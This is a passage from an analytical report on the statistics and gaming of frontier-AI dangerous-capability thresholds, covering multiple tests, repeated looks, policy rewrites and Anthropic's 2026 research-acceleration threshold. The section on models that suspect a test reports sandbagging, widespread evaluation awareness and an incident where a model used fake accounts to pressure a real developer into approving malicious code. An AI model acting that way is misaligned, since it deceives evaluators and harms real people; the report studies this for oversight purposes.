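| Any one test flags the model | 40% | Over 99.9% | 87% |
| At least three tests flag it | 1% | Over 99.9% | 6% |
| All ten tests flag it | Almost never | 11% | Almost never |

A developer can therefore reasonably count votes among tests of the same ability, but not among tests for different dangers.

These figures assume the tests are independent, but tests of one model usually have something in common. Poor elicitation, for instance, can lower every score at once. If the ten results always agreed, they would be equivalent to one test, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power under all three rules. Most real sets of tests fall between independence and complete agreement, so ten tests that share a software setup protect against misses less than their number suggests.

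A single test can also contain an all-or-nothing rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test in which the model tries to design viral DNA that would get past suppliers' safety screening. To reach even the lower of two levels of concern, a model must meet all five grading criteria for all ten viruses with at least one method. If only one method were available, a model that succeeded on each virus 80 percent of the time would reach that level in 11 percent of tests. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically.

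### Showing that a model is below every line

Under a rule-out standard, a developer needs evidence from every test that the model is safe, so adding tests doesn't make an unsafe model easier to clear. Suppose a policy has ten lines, and a developer clears a model only if ten tests each show, at the 5 percent level, that it is below the corresponding line. If a model is over the fourth line, the developer can clear it only if the fourth test gives a wrong answer, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The other nine tests can only make clearance less likely.

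So the chance of wrongly clearing the model is at most 5 percent, whichever line it is over and however closely the tests are related, and the developer needs no correction for having run ten tests. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle, because "below every line" is the intersection of ten claims and its opposite, "over at least one line", is a union.

That protection disappears if one favorable test is enough to clear a model. When ten independent tests measure the same ability, a model over the threshold has a 40 percent chance of at least one result that wrongly shows it to be safe. A developer that wanted such a result could look for one.

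Requiring a favorable result on every test makes harmless models fail more often. The trial with 118 people per arm in the previous section had about a 90 percent chance of clearing a model with no effect. Ten independent trials of that size, one for each line, would all clear such a model only about 35 percent of the time. To bring the overall figure back to 90 percent, each trial would need about 207 people per arm.

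A developer that starts by assuming its model is safe, and finds that its tests raise too many false alarms, might use the Bonferroni correction. This divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of ten tests gets a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent and the family-wise rate stays at or below 5 percent. But each test then requires stronger evidence of danger, so a test with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level has only about 46 percent at the 0.5 percent level. A model over the line on all ten tests would still almost certainly trigger at least one alarm, but a model over just one line would trigger none about half the time, compared with 13 percent before the correction.

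The Bonferroni correction makes sense for a scientist who might otherwise report a false discovery, or for an employer who might be accused on the basis of one unlucky comparison among many. In a test for dangerous abilities, it protects the developer from false alarms but puts the public at risk by making a real danger easier to miss. Reducing false alarms may still be worthwhile if they become so common that staff stop taking them seriously. Collecting about 1.9 times as much data for each test would allow the stricter significance level without losing power.

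### Looking again at the same model

Testers often check their results before they have finished collecting data. Suppose they compare people with and without a model's help, and run a standard 5 percent significance test after each of five equal batches of volunteers. If the model has no effect, there is still about a 14 percent chance that at least one of the five tests will show a significant difference. With five separate trials, the chance would be 23 percent. It is lower here because each test after the first reuses the earlier data.

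Under a rule-out standard, repeated looks are risky because the developer can stop at the first one that clears the model. The chance of wrongly clearing a model exactly at the threshold rises from 2.5 percent with one look to about 7 percent with five. Sequential statistical designs allow for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would.

A developer can have good reason to change its mind between looks. Between its two announcements about Astra, OpenAI saw the model carry out working attacks on real software, which were very unlikely to have happened by chance.

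### Testing models that keep improving

Testing a series of models is different from testing one model repeatedly, because the ability being measured changes from one model to the next. The distinction is less clear in practice, since developers also test models that are still being trained. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. Anthropic tests copies of a model saved at several points in training, and bases its final decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

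A snapshot's result may not hold for the finished model. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early Mythos 5.2 snapshot on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the model's release. METR already judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

Developers should judge each model separately at the ordinary error rate, without a Bonferroni correction across the year's models. The correction would make each model harder to flag because the developer had tested others, even though the later models are the most likely to be over the threshold.

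When each model is better than the last, chance mostly affects when the developer notices that one has crossed the threshold. Suppose five successive models have true success rates of 42, 46, 50, 54 and 58 percent, the cutoff is 50 percent, and the developer tests each on a fresh set of 100 tasks. The third model is the first whose true rate reaches the cutoff. The first alarm has a 29 percent chance of coming too early, a 38 percent chance of coming with the third model, and a 33 percent chance of coming later or not at all. If the models appeared ten weeks apart, an alarm that came one model late would leave the third in use for ten weeks without the safeguards it needed.

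Developers can save effort by comparing a new model with one they have already tested. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its research-automation threshold because the model did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. The inference is reasonable, but if Anthropic had wrongly cleared Mythos 5, the comparison could not have revealed the mistake.

### The best of several setups

A developer may try five software setups and keep the best score. If all five are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be too high by about 1.2 standard errors on average. On a test of 100 tasks with a true success rate near 50 percent, that is almost 6 percentage points. In the earlier example, where the model's true rate is 45 percent and the cutoff is 50 percent, keeping the best of five scores raises the chance of a false alarm from about 18 percent to about 64 percent.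 The bias is smaller if all the setups are tested on the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises all their scores.

In a capability test, this bias leads to false alarms rather than misses. It is also small compared with the error that using the best setup helps to avoid, such as the gap of almost 30 points between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. A developer can use the best setup and avoid the bias by choosing the setup on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

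The bias is dangerous when a high score means safety. A developer that tests its safeguards five times and reports the highest refusal rate will make them look better than they are. Reporting the lowest of five capability scores would also make a model look safer than it is.

OpenAI scores ExploitBench on everything a model achieves across five attempts at each flaw, which is appropriate if an attacker could also try five times. But the cutoff has to account for how much repeated attempts raise scores. A model that solves each task 20 percent of the time would solve about 67 percent of them at least once in five independent attempts.

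Mythos 5.1's result on one test depended on whether its average or its maximum score was used. The model had to predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. Anthropic set its higher cutoff at the best result among 57 human participants and compared it with the model's average over eight runs. One run beat the best person at prediction, but the average did not pass. Because the human score was selected as the best of 57, it probably benefited from some luck. Comparing it with the model's average makes the test more likely to miss a capable model, especially if a team using the model could tell which of its eight attempts was best.

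### Mythos 5.1 and the upper weapons threshold

That RNA test was part of the evidence on Anthropic's upper weapons threshold, for models that can replace a leading specialist. The company used these tests:

| Test | Cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists plan an attack with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | None given | Median of 2 in biology; nobody gave a 4 |
| Anthropic's science fellows try to design a dangerous agent | None given | Plans only marginally feasible |
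| Biologists plan a defense against an engineered crop disease | None given | Generalists came close to specialists |
| The model predicts and designs RNA sequences | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 people; average above the best of them | Passed the first on both prediction and design |
| The model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble | Reasoning alone beats a standard protein model | Passed |

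Anthropic calls the automated tests (the last two) "necessary but not sufficient" for its decision. It weighs them together with the experts' reports and gives no numerical rule for combining the two. Mythos 5.1 passed three of the five numerical cutoffs (the RNA test has two each for prediction and design). Anthropic still placed it below the threshold because the experts had found four weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying: a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment, occasional misreporting of published findings, and badly judged technical detail.

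In effect, a model crosses the threshold only if it passes the automated tests and has no serious weaknesses. This resembles the rule that all ten tests must flag a model, and it carries the same risk of misses. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a model that had overcome two of the four weaknesses would still be below the threshold.

The approach is easier to defend if replacing a leading specialist requires every one of these skills, because one serious weakness would then be good evidence that the model falls short. But the threshold concerns a well-resourced team using the model, and that team might supply some of the missing judgment. Better prompts and software also reduced the weaknesses, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

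Anthropic also relied on a comparison with Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 showed modest gains but no significant improvement in the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below the threshold. Anthropic had called the Mythos 5 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and an error in it would probably carry over to Mythos 5.1. As a precaution, Anthropic gave both models tighter restrictions on biology research than its weaker ones, which limits the damage if either was wrongly judged to be below the threshold.

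The rule for combining test results matters only when the tests disagree. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra separate cutoffs on its tests for the Critical level in biology. The model fell well short on three of them, so no way of combining those three results would have flagged it. One of the three required it to design better DNA sequences than a freely available program 90 percent of the time, and it did so 11 percent of the time.

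Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed twelve developers' policies and found that vague commitments made the companies' decisions hard to predict. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2. In a new planning exercise, graders estimated that teams using the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 for teams using Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below the upper weapons threshold, but asked what higher number would have put it over.

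## Gaming near the cutoff

When a developer commits to a clear numerical threshold, its staff know which side of it is cheaper for the company. If a model scores close to the threshold, a small change in its score can move it to the cheaper side.

Under a bright-line rule, a developer gains most from lowering a model's score when the model is near the cutoff, where it is hardest to classify. Suppose a developer must spend $50 million on safeguards if a model solves at least 50 of 100 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 52 percent will reach the cutoff about 69 percent of the time. If a shortcut in elicitation lowers that rate to 48 percent, the chance falls to about 38 percent, an expected saving of roughly $15 million. The same 4-point reduction would save almost nothing on a model with a true rate of 70 percent, which would almost certainly reach the cutoff either way. If the required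 spending instead rose gradually, by $500,000 for each point of score, losing 4 points would save $2 million at any true success rate.

At OpenAI and Anthropic no single score decides the outcome, so the same pressure also falls on the people who interpret the scores.

### Layoffs that pass the test

Employers have worked near a bright-line threshold, the four-fifths rule, for decades. In *An analysis of the properties of a potential replacement*, Jaikes and Rodriguez describe firms that plan a layoff, calculate the ratios, and change the list of names until the statistics pass. Suppose, with numbers like theirs, that a firm intends to keep 17 of 30 women and 11 of 15 men. It would keep 57 percent of the women and 73 percent of the men, a ratio of 0.77, which is below the 0.8 the rule requires. Keeping one more woman raises the ratio to 0.82. The firm could instead reach private settlements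 with two of the women it is laying off and leave them out of the count, which gives 17 of 28 and a ratio of 0.83. Either change lets the firm pass without altering whatever led it to choose the other women for dismissal.

Law firms and economic consultancies sell this kind of planning, and the consultancies advertise it. Jaikes and Rodriguez cite a 2008 bulletin in which one law firm advised employers to run the statistics through a lawyer, because attorney-client privilege would then partly protect any later changes to the list. That makes the practice hard to study. Jaikes and Rodriguez give no figures for how many employers use these services to get around the rule, and some surely use them to find and fix real disparities. There also seems to be no published evidence that employers' ratios cluster just above 0.80, as they would if many firms stopped adjusting as soon as they passed.

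They propose raising the threshold to 0.90 when there is evidence that a firm has adjusted its results to pass. The firm in the example would then have to keep three additional women, rather than one, to pass. The higher threshold makes gaming harder and catches more discrimination, but it also produces more false alarms. A firm that can adjust its list to reach 0.80 can also often adjust it to reach 0.90.

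### A test that becomes a target

Courts use statistical tests to check how an employer's practice affected real applicants, while software developers use the same tests as they build hiring systems. Raghavan and Kim argue in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that this changes what passing a test means. A typical developer builds a model, compares selection rates across groups, removes the data that contribute to any significant difference, and rebuilds the model until it passes. Firms describe this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination. It may also be a way to avoid lawsuits, since a plaintiff who cannot show a disparity usually cannot make the employer justify its method.

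A developer can pass just by repeating the test. In the earlier example of 50 men and 50 women with a true ratio of 0.70, the observed ratio reaches 0.80 by chance about 29 percent of the time. A developer that rebuilt its model five times without improving it, and tested each version on new applicants, would pass at least once about 82 percent of the time.

Some software searches for the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.80. If accuracy falls as the ratio rises, the search will stop at 0.80 or just above it. Results would then cluster at the threshold even though nobody had acted dishonestly, and with new applicants the ratio would fall below 0.80 about half the time.

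A firm can also choose a passing score that raises the ratio. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above 80 on an exam, while 90 men and 80 women score above 50. A passing score of 80 gives a ratio of 0.67, and a passing score of 50 gives 0.89. If the firm interviews people in order of their scores, the men keep their advantage. Raghavan and Kim warn that an early hiring stage can pass while hiding unequal rankings that matter later.

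An AI developer could change a model until it scored just below a cutoff. The policy would have worked if the change removed the dangerous ability. But if it removed only the knowledge needed for the test questions, the score would no longer be evidence about the ability.

### Elicitation, tests and timing

Weak elicitation is well documented, including by developers. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers take several answers and keep the best. Anthropic judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities to be low, and began tracking such gaps. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that testers omitted these techniques to stay below a cutoff.

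A developer can also bias its results without anyone intending to. Staff have more reason to look for a fault in the test when a score is alarming than when it is reassuring. Suppose a developer reruns a test only when the score reaches the cutoff, and then relies on the second result. The model with a true rate of 52 percent would reach the cutoff in both tests only about 48 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a single test.

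Developers also have some freedom to choose the tests. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had replaced the placeholder tasks its policy specified for measuring autonomy with tasks it believed were a better measure, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first. In September 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. A developer that is free to skip a test could do so when it expects a bad result, although skipping a test doesn't show what the result would have been.

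A developer can also game a threshold through its choice of baseline. If it compares each model with the last, it can report a small gain every time. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, limits this. For its upper weapons threshold, Anthropic compares a model's effect with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

The documented lapse in timing is small. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, used the extra time to improve elicitation, and then lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. If a model's score rises by 2 points a month, a six-month interval allows a rise of 12 points between tests instead of 6. Better elicitation may or may not make up for that. A developer could also schedule its tests just before a planned improvement in its tools, but none of these disclosures shows a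 developer doing so.

### The wording of results

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated AI research was very low, based partly on an internal survey about model use. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

Suppose a company asks 20 people whether a model can do a certain job, 19 say no, and one does not reply. Counting the missing answer as a no gives 0 out of 20, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the share who would say yes at about 14 percent. Counting only the replies gives 0 out of 19 and a limit of about 15 percent. But if the missing person would have said yes, the count is 1 out of 20 and the limit is about 22 percent. So counting missing answers as no matters mainly if people who would say yes are less likely to reply.

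METR objected more strongly to the survey itself. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized the small sample, the framing, and the coarse questions, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. A reader who had only Anthropic's summary would have thought the evidence stronger than it was, though none of this shows that Anthropic meant to mislead.

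METR could find these problems because Anthropic gave it access, but such access can come with conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

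### Rewriting the threshold

A developer can also leave the score alone and move the line. Anthropic published seven versions of its policy between March 2025 and July 2026, and its policy page, updated on December 2, still lists the last of them as current. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company explained that as models improved, safety would depend more on having the right safeguards in place. These were the main changes to the thresholds and what they trigger:

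| Date | Developer | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Split the AI-research threshold into two levels and added one for help to state weapons programs with moderate resources | To clarify which thresholds need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed the release of "high" risk models with safeguards | To focus on specific risks and on whether safeguards work |
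| February 2026 | Anthropic | Separated its own plans from industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone | If one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Specified that a doubling in the pace of AI progress means progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Narrowed the upper weapons threshold from models that "significantly help" to models that "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | To better track the threat it was concerned about |

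OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). That limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what the model can do, so comparing the two directly makes the change look larger than it was. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible, but raised concerns about where OpenAI had set the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks, and criticized OpenAI for not specifying how confident it had to be in its safeguards.

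Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite drew stronger criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the new policy lets Anthropic announce that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still proceed.

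A developer can also reduce the safeguards that crossing a threshold requires. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The company called this a minor revision and activated the standard for Claude Opus 4 later that month.

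Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two updated thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel weapons. The February version of the research threshold referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Since July, the pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Suppose progress averaged 10 points a year on some index from 2018 to 2024, and the fastest sustained rate was 13. The old threshold would be 20 points a year and the new one 26 or higher, so a year with 23 points would cross only the old one. The current text does set a low standard of proof, since Anthropic need only find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling.

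The change to the weapons threshold had a more visible effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that the August report places Anthropic's models below the new threshold while conceding that they may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers. That concession would have been hard to reconcile with the same finding under the earlier wording, "significantly help".

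The new wording is defensible because, if the main obstacle to a novel weapon is a shortage of leading specialists, a threshold about replacing them is closer to the danger than one about any significant help. The change also relieved Anthropic of fewer obligations than it might have, since the current policy calls for protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on a wider range of uses at this threshold, and the company had already restricted biology research on its strongest models as a precaution. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted expert substitution as the primary scenario but worried that Anthropic would now overlook other routes to a weapon. Mowshowitz also found the new research threshold harder to parse but acceptable.

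The timing of a revision is weak evidence of its motive, because developers learn most about a threshold's faults when a model approaches it, which is also when they gain most from moving it. For example, OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Axios reported, while still working out whether Astra had reached the Critical level.

Even an honest revision makes a threshold less reliable if the developer bases it on the result. Suppose a developer has a cutoff of 50 percent but moves it to 55 whenever a model scores from 50 to 54. Its real cutoff is then 55, so the model with a true rate of 52 percent would face safeguards about 31 percent of the time, rather than the 69 percent implied by the published rule.

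Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good release decisions so far, but still wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and wants developers to accept some real disadvantages to keep a rule they have come to think mistaken. More specific wording has not settled disagreements about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

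### Models that suspect a test

An AI model might sandbag, or score below its ability, if it recognizes a test and would lose something by scoring well, such as its freedom to act. It could also put in less effort without any plan to deceive. Mowshowitz thinks testers would probably catch deliberate sandbagging over time, but might miss underperformance from a lack of motivation.

Sandbagging requires some awareness of being tested, or at least a habit that testing triggers. That awareness has become common. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than how much it can do. AISI also warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The 96 percent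 figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested or that it hid an ability, but it does mean that testers can seldom observe this model when it doesn't suspect a test.

Testers might try to measure the effect of the model's suspicion that it is being tested by comparing its behavior with and without that suspicion. In 1,000 runs, only about 40 would contain no stated suspicion. If the model misbehaved in 1 percent of such runs, testers would see no misbehavior in those 40 about two-thirds of the time. The 40 runs might also differ from the rest in other ways, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

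Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the incident and found that the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model believed no real people were involved.

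Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either would explain the test results, but only better training gives reason to expect good behavior outside the test.

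Sandbagging can only lower the score on a capability test. If a model could solve 60 percent of the tasks but deliberately fails a quarter of those, its expected score is 45 percent. As with weak elicitation, adding more tasks would only make the testers more confident in the wrong score.

A tester who suspects sandbagging should therefore extend the interval upward rather than widen it equally on both sides. If the model might have failed up to a quarter of the tasks it could solve, a score of 45 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 45 to 60 percent, before allowing for sampling error. Adding other tests may not help, because the model could hold back on all of them, and testers cannot tell from the scores alone how much it held back.

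Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that test awareness may be more common, and its models' covert capabilities stronger, than it believes. It still considers strong covert capabilities unlikely. Mowshowitz summarizes the evidence as showing that the models do badly when they have to disguise what they are doing or reason without writing their thoughts down. He agrees that Anthropic is probably right for now, but points out that this evidence also comes from tests, and a model good enough at hiding its abilities could do badly on those too.

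### Looking for a heap of results

In other fields, researchers can look for gaming without observing it directly. Economists do this with exam marks and reported incomes, where many people have a reason to land on one side of a cutoff. They count the results in each narrow band, fit one smooth curve to the counts below the cutoff and another to the counts above it, and compare the heights of the two curves at the cutoff. If nobody is adjusting results, there is usually no reason for the counts to jump there, so a large jump suggests that some people have adjusted theirs to cross the cutoff.

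An agency could apply this to hiring if it collected impact ratios from thousands of employers, but it would have to allow for small applicant pools. When ten men and ten women apply and the employer hires five of the men, the only possible ratio between 0.60 and 1 is 0.80. Small employers will therefore produce a cluster at the 0.80 threshold even if none of them adjusts anything.

There are too few AI model results to detect gaming from an excess of scores just below a cutoff. Suppose scores near the cutoff would normally split evenly between a band just above it and a band just below it, and developers push half the models in the upper band into the lower one. The split becomes 75 to 25, and a researcher would need about 30 results within the bands for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. If a developer tests eight models a year and a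 quarter of them score that close to the cutoff, collecting 30 results on one test would take 15 years. Five results could not be significant even if all five fell just below the cutoff, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 6 percent of the time.

Pooling results across tests and developers would give more data, but 20 tests of one model provide much less information than tests of 20 models, because their results are related. Successive models also improve, so a run of scores below a cutoff may only mean that no model has reached it yet. The method would miss a rewritten threshold, because rewriting it doesn't change the scores. It would also miss a model that sandbagged and scored far below the cutoff. Even a pooled check would require developers to publish every cutoff in advance and every score afterwards, including scores from tests they later dropped.

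## A case on the line: Anthropic's doubling threshold in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one of the few numerical thresholds in any frontier safety policy. In the second half of 2026, the company's estimate was almost exactly at that threshold.

The threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, which it considers easier to measure and which could bring on the other dangers the policy covers sooner. Either a model that could replace the company's whole research staff or a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress would meet the threshold. The second criterion became contentious.

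### What counts as a doubling

Version 3.4 of the policy sets two conditions for the threshold. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect or the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, whichever is faster. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

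Because progress compounds, doubling its rate means squaring a year's gain. In the policy's own example, a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and gets three times as much out of each unit, for a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years' progress in one, and the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. More generally:

gain in one year = 9ᵏ

If the acceleration factor k is 1.97, the gain is 76-fold, which nobody could distinguish in practice from the threshold's 81-fold. The gain is 17-fold if k is 1.3 and 729-fold if k is 3. Anthropic writes "something like" 81-fold, so it doesn't treat the line as exact.

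### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and objected, among other things, that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

By August Anthropic was directly addressing how much AI sped up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production software, and that research was significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic did not think it had reached the doubling threshold, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

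METR also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

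A factor of 1.97 is both "below 2" and "about 2". Readers told that it is below 2 may picture 1.3 or 1.5 and conclude that Anthropic has some margin left. "About 2" would tell them that the company is at the line and may be over it. The public wording gave the side of the line the estimate fell on but left out how close it was, which was the more useful fact.

On November 5, METR published its review of the August report, in which it judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold. "Plausible" is weaker than "likely", and a model can cross an early-warning threshold like this one without being about to cause a disaster.

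### METR's estimate for October

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day and covered more recent evidence. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, interviews with staff, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. Several other figures were soon in circulation, and they measure different things:

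| Acceleration factor | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.97 | One indicator in the private August report |
| About 1.9 | The rise in Anthropic's benchmark index after October 2025, compared with its earlier pace |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The confidence interval for that 1.9, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same estimate under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed |
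| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not have surprised METR, given all its evidence |

The index, AECI, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 reflects uncertainty that more precise scores would not remove.

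Brinsa describes values near either end of the range from 1.3 to 3 as ones that would not have surprised METR, as do Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The range is therefore a judgment about all the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels it a "CI", or confidence interval, but it has no stated confidence level, so there is no basis for reading it as a 95 percent interval.

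A rough calculation from the benchmark interval shows how little the difference between 1.97 and 2 means. If 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95 percent interval, the standard error is about 16 percent. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, or about a tenth of a standard error. If all values were equally likely beforehand, an estimate of 1.97 leaves about a 46 percent chance that the true factor is over 2.

Anthropic would need a standard error of about 0.9 percent to show with 95 percent confidence that a factor estimated at 1.97 was below 2. If the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, that would take roughly 300 times as much data. Anthropic can add questions to its benchmarks, but it can't increase the number of models it releases by that much.

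An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 neither rules out a doubling nor proves one. Whether the threshold counts as met therefore depends on which of the two the developer has to do, as it did for small laboratory trials. Anthropic's policy is unclear on this point. The threshold is met if the company "determines" that the conditions hold, which suggests that someone has to establish the doubling, but the policy requires only plausibility for the cause of the doubling.

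### Which models and which baseline

The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. The unreleased models also make it harder to argue that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace. He writes that a skeptic could argue this from the public models alone.

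The change of 0.2 is more than six times the distance between 1.97 and the threshold. It also means outsiders, who can test only released models, would have estimated that Anthropic was further below the threshold than it was.

The choice of baseline has the opposite effect. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. METR compared the recent pace with the pace over a period of about 19 months, while the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained pace. If the index rose by an average of 12 points a year over the baseline period but by 14 during its fastest sustained stretch, a new pace of 24 points a year would be double the average but only 1.7 times the fastest pace.

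The baseline changed again in summaries of the result. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This comparison is easier to understand than one with March 2024 to October 2025, but it omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR's evidence is strongest for work that people can clearly specify and grade, and it is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended research, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

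Timing also makes the threshold hard to apply to the July models. The policy defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. If Anthropic's pace had doubled abruptly in mid-October 2025, the year to July 15, 2026 would have contained three months at the old pace and nine at the new one, or 1.75 years' worth of progress. On a strict reading, Anthropic could not have observed a full year of doubled progress until October 2026. Before then, it could have crossed the threshold only by extrapolating from a shorter period or by expecting the faster pace to continue. The words "observe or expect" allow both.

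### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It thought that much of the speedup in late 2025 probably came from something other than AI, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80 percent. This was a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the answer.

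The interviews help explain why. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought the biggest factor was probably hiring, which the policy specifically excludes as a cause. Both could be right about their own part of the company. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need to know how fast it would have progressed with the same new staff but no AI, and it has no comparison group that would show this.

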